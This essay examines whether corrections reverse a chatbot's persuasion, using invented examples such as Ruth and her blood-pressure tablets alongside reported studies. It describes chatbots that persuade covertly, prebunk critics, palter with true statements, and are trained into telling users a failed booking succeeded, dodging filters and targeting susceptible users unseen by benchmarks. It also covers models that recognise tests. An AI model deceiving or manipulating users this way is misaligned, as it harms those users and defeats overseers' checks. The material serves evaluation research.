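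A message can also grow more persuasive over time because people remember what it said but forget why they discounted it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. This is a particular danger for disclosures. Ruth's belief might fall to 33 when she reads that the company behind the chatbot sells a herbal remedy. Two months later, she may remember hearing that tablets stop working without a break but no longer connect the idea with that company.

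However, a rising rating does not prove that the chatbot's influence is coming back, as the invented experiment on microwaved vegetables illustrates. The table gives each group's average rating right after the rebuttal (b2) and a month later (b3).

| Group | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50 | 50 |
| Persuaded only | 64 | 56 |
| Rebuttal only | 38 | 46 |
| Persuaded, then rebuttal | 50 | 53 |

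The conversation's residual influence, which is the gap between the corrected participants and people who read only the rebuttal, has fallen from 12 points to 7. The corrected participants rose from 50 to 53, which could be mistaken for a relapse, but the rebuttal-only group rose more, from 38 to 46, because both groups are forgetting the rebuttal. The effect of the persuasion is fading as well. If the rebuttal-only group had stayed at 38 while the corrected group rose to 56, the residual influence would have grown to 18 points, and the persuasion would have outlasted its correction.

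Some corrections last. Beliefs about conspiracies and finance stayed weaker for as long as researchers followed participants, and only 5% of participants in the childhood memory study still had a false memory a year after the interviews. But all of these people had received a long explanation or a conversation about their own beliefs. A one-line notice in an app gives people much less to remember, so its effect may fade sooner.

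Companies could reduce the problem by repeating a correction when it would be most useful. For example, a chatbot that has given someone bad advice about blood pressure could remind her of the mistake the next time she mentions her tablets.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In most persuasion experiments, a participant has a single conversation about a subject the researcher chose. Many people worry more about a chatbot that they use for everything and that quietly favours one side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested such a chatbot in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants.

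Participants were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the first, a custom chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. In the second, participants used an unmodified chatbot. In the third, they did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, these effects would be about 1 and 9 points. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

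The open conversation had an effect similar to those in survey experiments, so the participants can't have been unusually hard to persuade. The effect of the hidden persuasion, estimated at 0.034, is probably too small to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were the same size and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.09, or less if Kalla adjusted for earlier attitudes. The true effect could then be as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

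Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. His result supports Tadepalli, who had already argued that persuasion in studies was not carrying over to the real world. It also fits the view that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention.

The average does not show whether the hidden persuasion did so little because few participants encountered it or because it convinced few of those who did. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people don't often ask chatbots about economic policy. If only one participant in ten ever raised the subject, and the arguments moved each of them by the full 0.36 standard deviations, the average for the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be the same if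 everyone had heard the arguments many times and hardly anyone had been convinced.

Under the first explanation, hidden persuasion works on anyone who gives it an opportunity, while under the second, people resist or overlook it. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing users of the modified and ordinary chatbots, including only participants who raised the policy in the first week, before the chatbot could have affected how often they discussed it.

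Timing may also have made the difference between the two methods look larger. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect may have had little time to fade before Kalla measured it, while any effect of the hidden persuasion in the first week had almost two months to fade. In the earlier British experiments, effects shrank by more than half within a month. Adjusting for this might double the estimated effect of the hidden persuasion, but it would still be far smaller than that of the open conversation.

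The experiment is the best evidence available here on ordinary use and political subjects, and it is reassuring. It provides much less evidence about subjects that users raise themselves. Ruth asked her health chatbot about her tablets because she was worried about them, and may ask again every month. A man who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him may discuss little else with a companion chatbot, for hours each evening. A scarcity of opportunities for persuasion may have protected Kalla's participants, but it does not protect these users.

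Kalla's chatbot argued against what people already thought, so they had some reason to resist it. Users have no such reason to resist a companion that encourages a suspicion they already have. A small average effect is also compatible with a large effect on a few heavy users, and 3,160 people chosen for a general experiment may include very few such users.

### How long use could make a belief harder to give up

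Prolonged use could strengthen a belief just because the chatbot keeps agreeing with it. Suppose Ruth starts at 20% and, whenever she mentions monthly breaks, the chatbot agrees that they are sensible. She thinks the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. If she counts each of ten conversations as separate evidence, her odds rise by a factor of about 58 (1.5^10), and her belief rises to 94%.

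This is a mistake, because a chatbot that repeats itself provides hardly any new information. If she had counted its agreement only once, her belief would have risen from 20% to 27%. If the chatbot agrees with whatever its users think, her belief should have stayed at 20%. Her mistake would also weaken a later correction. If a notice led her to disregard the latest conversation but not the nine before it, her belief would fall only from 94% to 91%.

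Ross, So and Lo found causal evidence that one undirected conversation can strengthen a false belief. In their second experiment, some participants discussed a financial misconception with a model that had no instructions to correct it, some wrote down their own reasons for believing it, and some did an unrelated task. A belief counted as entrenched if it moved at least 5 points further in its original direction on a 200-point scale. This happened to 10.8% of people after the unrelated task, about 20% after writing down reasons, and 27.6% after the conversation. The group averages were too close to distinguish, so comparing only averages would have missed the difference in entrenchment.

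GPT-4o was not trying to mislead anyone, but when Ross, So and Lo repeatedly asked it whether it agreed with common misconceptions, its answers were inconsistent, and on average it agreed with several of them. It could easily have treated a costly mistake as a reasonable opinion when talking to a participant. Newer models may answer financial questions more accurately, but a chatbot that avoids contradicting people could have the same effect on any subject.

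Stronger beliefs are not always harder to correct, though. In the same experiment, a version of the model instructed to correct the misconception lowered belief by about 49 points compared with the unrelated task, and it was most effective on the beliefs people held most strongly. Nobody corrected the people whose beliefs had become entrenched, so the study can't show whether they would have been more resistant to correction. It provides evidence that a single conversation can strengthen a belief, but any claim about the effects of months of agreement is an extrapolation.

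People can entrench a belief without help, as did the group that wrote down reasons and the firefighter students who explained an invented relationship. Over several months, a chatbot can also help a user collect apparent evidence. If it suggests that Ruth keep a diary of her good days without tablets, she may have half a year of entries by the time a notice withdraws the chatbot's original claim.

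The pharmacist could account for the diary by explaining that some blood pressure tablets cause tiredness, and that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so feeling well does not mean she is safe. A test that included only the notice would make her belief look more firmly fixed than it is.

Dependence on one source could make her less likely to speak to the pharmacist at all. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, an Argentine news report, describes an indirectly relevant experiment. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Those who stopped for two weeks reported seeing more people in person and spending more time socially. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would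 previously have given to an AI.

They also reported slightly less loneliness, but the effect was smaller than the study was designed to detect, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to suspect that AI use displaces some conversations with other people, in which a user might hear that she is wrong.

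The same method would work well for studying beliefs. Researchers could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot about a particular subject and pay a random half of them to stop for a month. If a belief weakened in that half but not in the other, the conversations had been helping to maintain it. This is one of the few ethical ways to study intensive use, because it doesn't require deceiving participants. Researchers would still have to choose participants carefully, since losing access to the chatbot could distress someone who relies on it for companionship.

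Long studies of this kind have to account for participants who might consult other chatbots for a second opinion. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, reran its analysis with a measure of how often participants used AI outside the study. Only four of 71 estimates changed their level of statistical significance, so outside use was not distorting the main results. The study also measured how close participants felt to the model, whether they relied on it too much, and whether they regretted anything.

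### When the chatbot answers the critics first

A chatbot could also prepare its user to dismiss people who disagree with it. Researchers have studied this technique, called inoculation or prebunking, mainly as a defence against misinformation. They warn people about a misleading tactic, or show them a weakened version of a false argument with its refutation, so that the full argument is less convincing when they meet it later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* calls the approach promising, but notes that researchers have to anticipate the specific tactics people will meet and that the protection often doesn't carry over well to other subjects.

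Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to prebunk election misinformation through articles and chatbot conversations. Their two-wave experiment began with 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 election. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that even a simple warning, read before talking to a persuasive model, can help people resist political persuasion.

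The technique can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Ruth's chatbot might tell her that her pharmacist will say her blood pressure rises in a week without tablets. It might add that pharmacists say that to everyone, and that the rise is only her body adjusting. When the pharmacist does say it, Ruth has an answer ready, and she may trust the chatbot more because its prediction was correct.

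In terms of Bayes' rule, the chatbot has changed how much weight Ruth gives the pharmacist's warning. Suppose she is 60% confident in the claim about breaks, and would normally think the pharmacist six times as likely to give the warning if the claim is false as if it is true. Hearing the warning would then lower her confidence to 20%. But if she now believes he would give it either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she stays at 60%. Her reasoning from that point is sound. The error is in what the chatbot told her about pharmacists, so only repeating the facts about blood pressure won't correct it.

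DiGiuseppe and Robison have causal evidence for part of this. In their experiment, warning participants that the model was biased against their party made its correction of an economic misconception 28% less effective. Discrediting the critic in advance therefore weakened good evidence but left most of the correction's effect intact. The participants had read only one short message from strangers, and they received the correction almost immediately. An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show whether daily warnings from a trusted companion would have a larger effect or would make some users suspicious of the companion instead.

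To weaken this defence, someone would have to address the claim about pharmacists directly. Ruth's sister could point out that the pharmacist earns the same salary whatever Ruth takes, or Ruth could check the advice in a source independent of him. A reversal test for long-term use should therefore include corrections from several people, since a user whom a chatbot has turned against pharmacists may still listen to a nurse or a friend.

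### Conversation logs, regret and simulations

Researchers can observe intensive use directly by reading logs of real conversations, with users' permission. A log can show that a man mentioned suspicions about his neighbours once in January and every night by March, and that the chatbot agreed with him more and more firmly. But this evidence is correlational. His suspicions may have grown for other reasons, such as an illness or an argument over a fence, and led him both to talk to the chatbot more and to phrase his questions so that it would agree. People who already hold unusual beliefs may also be more likely to use chatbots intensively.

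If the man writes in May that he should never have listened to the chatbot, his message is good evidence that he now rejects its influence. But counting expressions of regret is a poor way to measure lock-in, because someone whose belief is locked in sees nothing to regret. If 50 users out of 1,000 express regret and 50 others are still convinced of something false, the count will include only those who recovered. A chatbot that became better at keeping people convinced would even appear safer, because fewer of its users would express regret.

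Researchers can also simulate prolonged use, with language models playing the users or with equations that describe how beliefs spread between people and machines. Simulations can show that a certain kind of feedback would be enough to fix a belief in place. In Ruth's ten conversations, for example, the rise to 94% follows entirely from the assumption that she treats repeated agreement as new evidence. Only data from real people can show whether they do the same.

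A long experiment on a harmless subject could provide some of that data. Researchers might ask people planning a vegetable garden to use a chatbot for two months, and have it support a disputed belief, such as that evening watering is better than morning watering. With half of the participants, the chatbot would mention the idea once. With the other half, it would endorse the idea every week and ask them to explain why it works and predict what sceptical gardeners will say. Everyone would then read the same case for the other view. To separate lock-in from ordinary strengthening, the researchers would also need a third group, brought to the same level of belief as the weekly group by a single persuasive conversation just before the correction. If the weekly group recovered less than the third group, two months of agreement would have made the belief harder to undo as well as stronger.

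## Why a model that adapts can make the tests fail

The tests described so far measure a chatbot that doesn't change. But companies keep training their models, sometimes on users' reactions or on test results, which changes how the models persuade. A test that works well on one version may therefore miss much of the next version's influence.

This can happen without the model or the company that trains it planning to mislead anyone. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Suppose the company behind Ruth's health chatbot rewards it for selling the herbal remedy and deducts points whenever a fact-checker finds a false statement. Sales pitches with false claims will become rarer, but those that just leave out the remedy's side effects will earn full marks and become more common.

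### Training that rewards a score

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. These increases in deception occurred even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

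In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

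The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model learned to talk users out of making the booking. The filter caught lies much better than it caught discouragement, so training favoured discouragement.

Adding ordinary safety training had a similar result. It improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in a task where the model acted as a therapist. A company that looked only at the public tests would have thought the training had worked.

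These experiments show that training can move harmful behaviour to places where a filter or benchmark misses it. Neither used a reversal test, so it is only a prediction that the same would happen if a company trained a model to leave little influence after a correction. Such training would probably favour influence on whatever the final rating does not measure. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and on petition signing, so a model might lose its influence over ratings and keep its influence over actions. Training that rewarded lasting beliefs could also teach a model to discredit critics in advance.

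Even a developer who never trains on a test can distort its results by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, all of which truly leave 5 points of influence after a correction. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and each group has 200 people, chance will typically move each result about 2 points up or down. The lowest of the 20 results will be about 1.3 points on average. The company could release that version in good faith as its safest, although it is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen version again on new participants would reveal the mistake.

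### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues tested a rule much like the fact-checker's. In their third experiment, with 818 participants, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, it still raised belief by 4.55 points on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), gives 4.83. An automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of the model's claims at 90 out of 100 when it argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against one.

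The average understates the effect of conversations in which the model argued for the theory as instructed. In about 15% of conversations it did not really do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In many of these, the model began by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. The earlier version's figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the other conversations, which is roughly two thirds of the effect in the second experiment, where the model was free to lie. The paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its averages fit only if about 67% of the effect remained. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model may have followed its instructions mainly on theories that true statements could support.

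Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering as one of the ways language models show disregard for the truth. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of distortion in language models' factually grounded text, draws on older research that found that emphasis, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can change how people interpret accurate information.

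Suppose a chatbot tries to turn residents against a new cycle lane. It truthfully tells them that four cyclists crashed there this year, compared with two on the same road last year. It doesn't mention that three times as many people now cycle there, so the risk per journey has fallen by a third. There is nothing to retract, because both numbers are correct. If a notice told residents to disregard this accurate information, many would sensibly refuse.

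Most of the influence would therefore remain after a retraction, but the same would be true after honest advice with good evidence. The test would work better if the correction supplied the missing number of cyclists. Researchers could then compare these residents with others who had seen all the numbers from the start. If the two groups still differed, the order in which people learned the facts would still be influencing them. But researchers would have to find out what the chatbot left out, which is much harder than checking what it said.

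The third conspiracy experiment included the same correction and final rating as the first two. The main text gives no figure for the change, and a caption in the supplement describes the reductions only as "sizable". An exact figure would still not show how well a retraction alone works, because the correcting model could also argue against the theory. The experiment shows that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements. It is reasonable to infer that a retraction alone would then fail, but nobody tested this.

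A chatbot may also influence a user without introducing any claim of its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, looked for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality. The most common cause was the assistant agreeing too readily with users' existing beliefs, most often about what other people were thinking. Invented facts were less important. If a man says his sister secretly despises him and the chatbot praises his instincts, a correction has to address his own idea, and he may take it as an attack on his judgement.

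Counting manipulative tactics would not solve the problem, since Akbulut and colleagues found that their frequency does not consistently predict success.

### Influence on a few users

A model can score well on average while misleading a few people. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce such a model. In their therapy task, some simulated users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged the behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no different from the original model's.

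The background information made this fairly easy, because it often implied that a susceptible user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the result also held when the researchers removed this hint and distinguished the users in other ways. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, but it does not support the idea that a model must intend to harm people before it will target them.

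Later work found that results vary with model size and task. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on three of the same tasks, with half of the simulated users susceptible. They measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to susceptible users than to others. This difference tended to shrink with model size in the therapy task (a correlation of −0.84), but to grow with size when the model acted as a general adviser (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

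Eshuijs and colleagues traced this reversal to features of the tasks, such as the role given to the model and whether it had to infer who was susceptible. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit users, but a sycophancy benchmark did in the general advice task, where success depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear. All 11 models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the study can't show what a frontier model would do. But it suggests that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

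Models can only target users they can tell apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. It then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Other members had already voted on each post.

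When the model had no information during training about what users wanted, it became more likely to side with all of them. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, it sided with people who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rate rose by 11 percentage points for posts that included a request to be told about any wrongdoing and by 13 for posts without a request.

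When the model could see users' goals during training, it learned to side with those seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with other people who were at fault less often than the original model had. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change in the models trained without access to users' goals.

An average would reveal a model that had become more agreeable to everyone, but it could miss one that targeted particular users. Suppose a model originally sides with 34% of people who are at fault. After training, it sides with 96% of them among the 10% of users who want validation, and 27% among the rest. The overall figure is still 34%, although the model now misleads nearly everyone in the first group who is at fault.

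Chatbots that remember their users have more information about them than the chatbots in most experiments do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that adding a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine frontier models and found that personalisation made them more willing to challenge a user's assumptions when acting as advisers, and less independent when acting as social peers. A test in which the chatbot has no prior information about participants could therefore overestimate or underestimate its influence in ordinary use.

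These studies measured what models wrote, mostly to simulated users. They show that training can produce targeting and that common benchmarks can miss it, but not that the targeted replies would change a real person's beliefs or that any such change would resist correction.

### How many participants a test would need

Suppose a chatbot raises a false belief by 40 points in 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average change is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points. Even without persuasion, people's ratings move up and down between one survey and the next, and suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires approximately

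people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 0.8²

This comes to about 9,800 people each in the persuaded and control groups. A company with a million users would have 20,000 people whose belief had risen by 40 points, but an experiment with 500 people per group would probably not detect the effect.

Finding out whether a correction worked is even harder. If it brought half of the affected people back to where they started and did nothing for the others, the remaining average difference would be 0.4 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The table compares this with two other approaches.

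| What researchers compare | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after persuasion | 0.8 points | 9,800 |
| Average change after a correction that helps half of those affected | 0.4 points | 39,200 |
| Share of people who rose by more than 40 points after persuasion | 3.2% against 2.3% | 4,600 |
| Average change among people selected as likely to be susceptible | 8 points | 130 |

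Counting large changes roughly halves the number of participants needed. The reduction isn't larger because, if changes follow a bell curve, 2.3% of the control group will rise by more than 40 points by chance. In practice, the reduction could be larger if most people gave nearly the same rating twice and very large changes were rare.

Screening for susceptible people helps much more. The last row assumes that a short questionnaire can identify a group in which one person in five is susceptible. This group could include at most a tenth of all users, so researchers would have to screen at least 1,300 people to find 130. That is still much easier than recruiting 9,800, but they would need to know what makes people susceptible before they run the test.

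### Recognising a test and sharing a mistake

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models, scoring above 0.7 for each (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A model may have this information without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For reversal tests, the problem is still a conjecture. It would arise only if a model persuaded people differently in the experiment than in ordinary use, and these findings don't show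 that any model has done so.

A test can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that the corrector shares the persuader's errors. In the first three conspiracy experiments, versions of GPT-4o both misled participants and corrected them. This probably did little harm, because the corrector had the persuader's instructions and so had reason to check for false claims. A model that invented evidence on request can usually identify it as invented. But if both models had learned the same outdated medical advice, the persuader would present it as correct and the corrector would leave it uncorrected.

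*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, are more likely to make the same mistakes. Accurate models also tend to share errors, so using a strong corrector from another company only partly solves the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

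Forecasts can also be wrong together because an event surprised everyone, so this correlation may overstate how often models share a mistake about a checkable fact. The evidence shows that models share errors in general, but not how often a shared error has spoiled a correction.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to report how many people remain far from their starting belief after a correction, along with the average. This would have revealed the one in ten people who stayed nearly convinced in the earlier invented experiment. But if a company is judged only on how many users remain more than 40 points above their starting belief, a model that leaves them all 35 points above it gets a perfect score, so researchers should also publish the whole distribution.

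Examining subgroups can find harm that is concentrated in a few people, but it also produces false alarms. If researchers run independent tests on 20 subgroups with no real effect, each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The conspiracy experiments show why subgroup findings need to be repeated. Political ideology affected how well persuasion worked in the first experiment, but this did not recur in the second or third. In all three, a general tendency to believe in conspiracies made arguments against a theory less effective relative to arguments for it.

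The subgroups that matter most may be the hardest to study. Researchers would have to ask people about loneliness, illness or dependence on a chatbot, and then expose some of them to persuasion. A safer first step is to let the model talk to simulated users with these characteristics and examine its replies, which could reveal obvious targeting. But Williams and colleagues found that AI judges were much worse at recognising subtle manipulation, and a simulated user can't show how a real person would respond to a correction.

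Keeping test results out of training would keep a test useful for longer, but developers would lose a direct way to improve their models. If a reversal test shows that a chatbot leaves people with false beliefs about medicines, its developer should want to use that information. One compromise is for developers to train on some tests while an outside organisation keeps others for the final assessment. The organisation would also have to limit how often a developer could try again, because repeated attempts with different versions would turn the final assessment into another form of training.

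Using correctors from several sources would reduce the risk of shared mistakes. For instance, a pharmacist could correct claims about medicines for one group, and an AI from another developer could do so for a second group. Human specialists are expensive and can talk to far fewer people than an AI can. They may also be less persuasive, so a belief that survives a pharmacist's correction isn't necessarily harder to reverse than one an AI has corrected. To compare two chatbots fairly, researchers need to use the same mix of correctors for both.

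Researchers can also vary the test without telling the developer in advance. They might change the subject, the delay before the correction, or the questions that measure how much of the belief change remains. Participants would still give consent and receive a full debriefing. Unannounced changes make it harder for training to fit a particular test, but they also make results harder to compare. If one model is tested on vitamins and another on immigration, a difference in how well participants recover may come from the subject. Keeping half of the test the same for every model would allow comparisons, and a model that did much better on the familiar half would deserve closer study.

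Laboratory variants can't cover everything people discuss with a chatbot. Williams and colleagues point out that targeted behaviour may appear only with inputs like those used in training, and outsiders usually don't have those inputs. Studies that follow ordinary users, with their consent, would include the memories, profiles and long conversations that experiments leave out. *Who's in Charge?* suggests why long conversations matter. In most of the groups of conversations it examined for distorted beliefs, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on, and users often sought out and built on what the assistant told them.

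The drawbacks are also greatest here. Conversations about health or family are private, and people who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse. As with other conversation logs, the evidence is only correlational.

Researchers could still run an experiment on the correction. When a company discovers that its chatbot has given bad advice, it could immediately send every affected user a clear notice and also offer a random half of the consenting users a conversation with a specialist. A survey a month later would show whether the conversation helped more people stop believing the advice. The experiment would also include people whose beliefs researchers could not ethically have induced.
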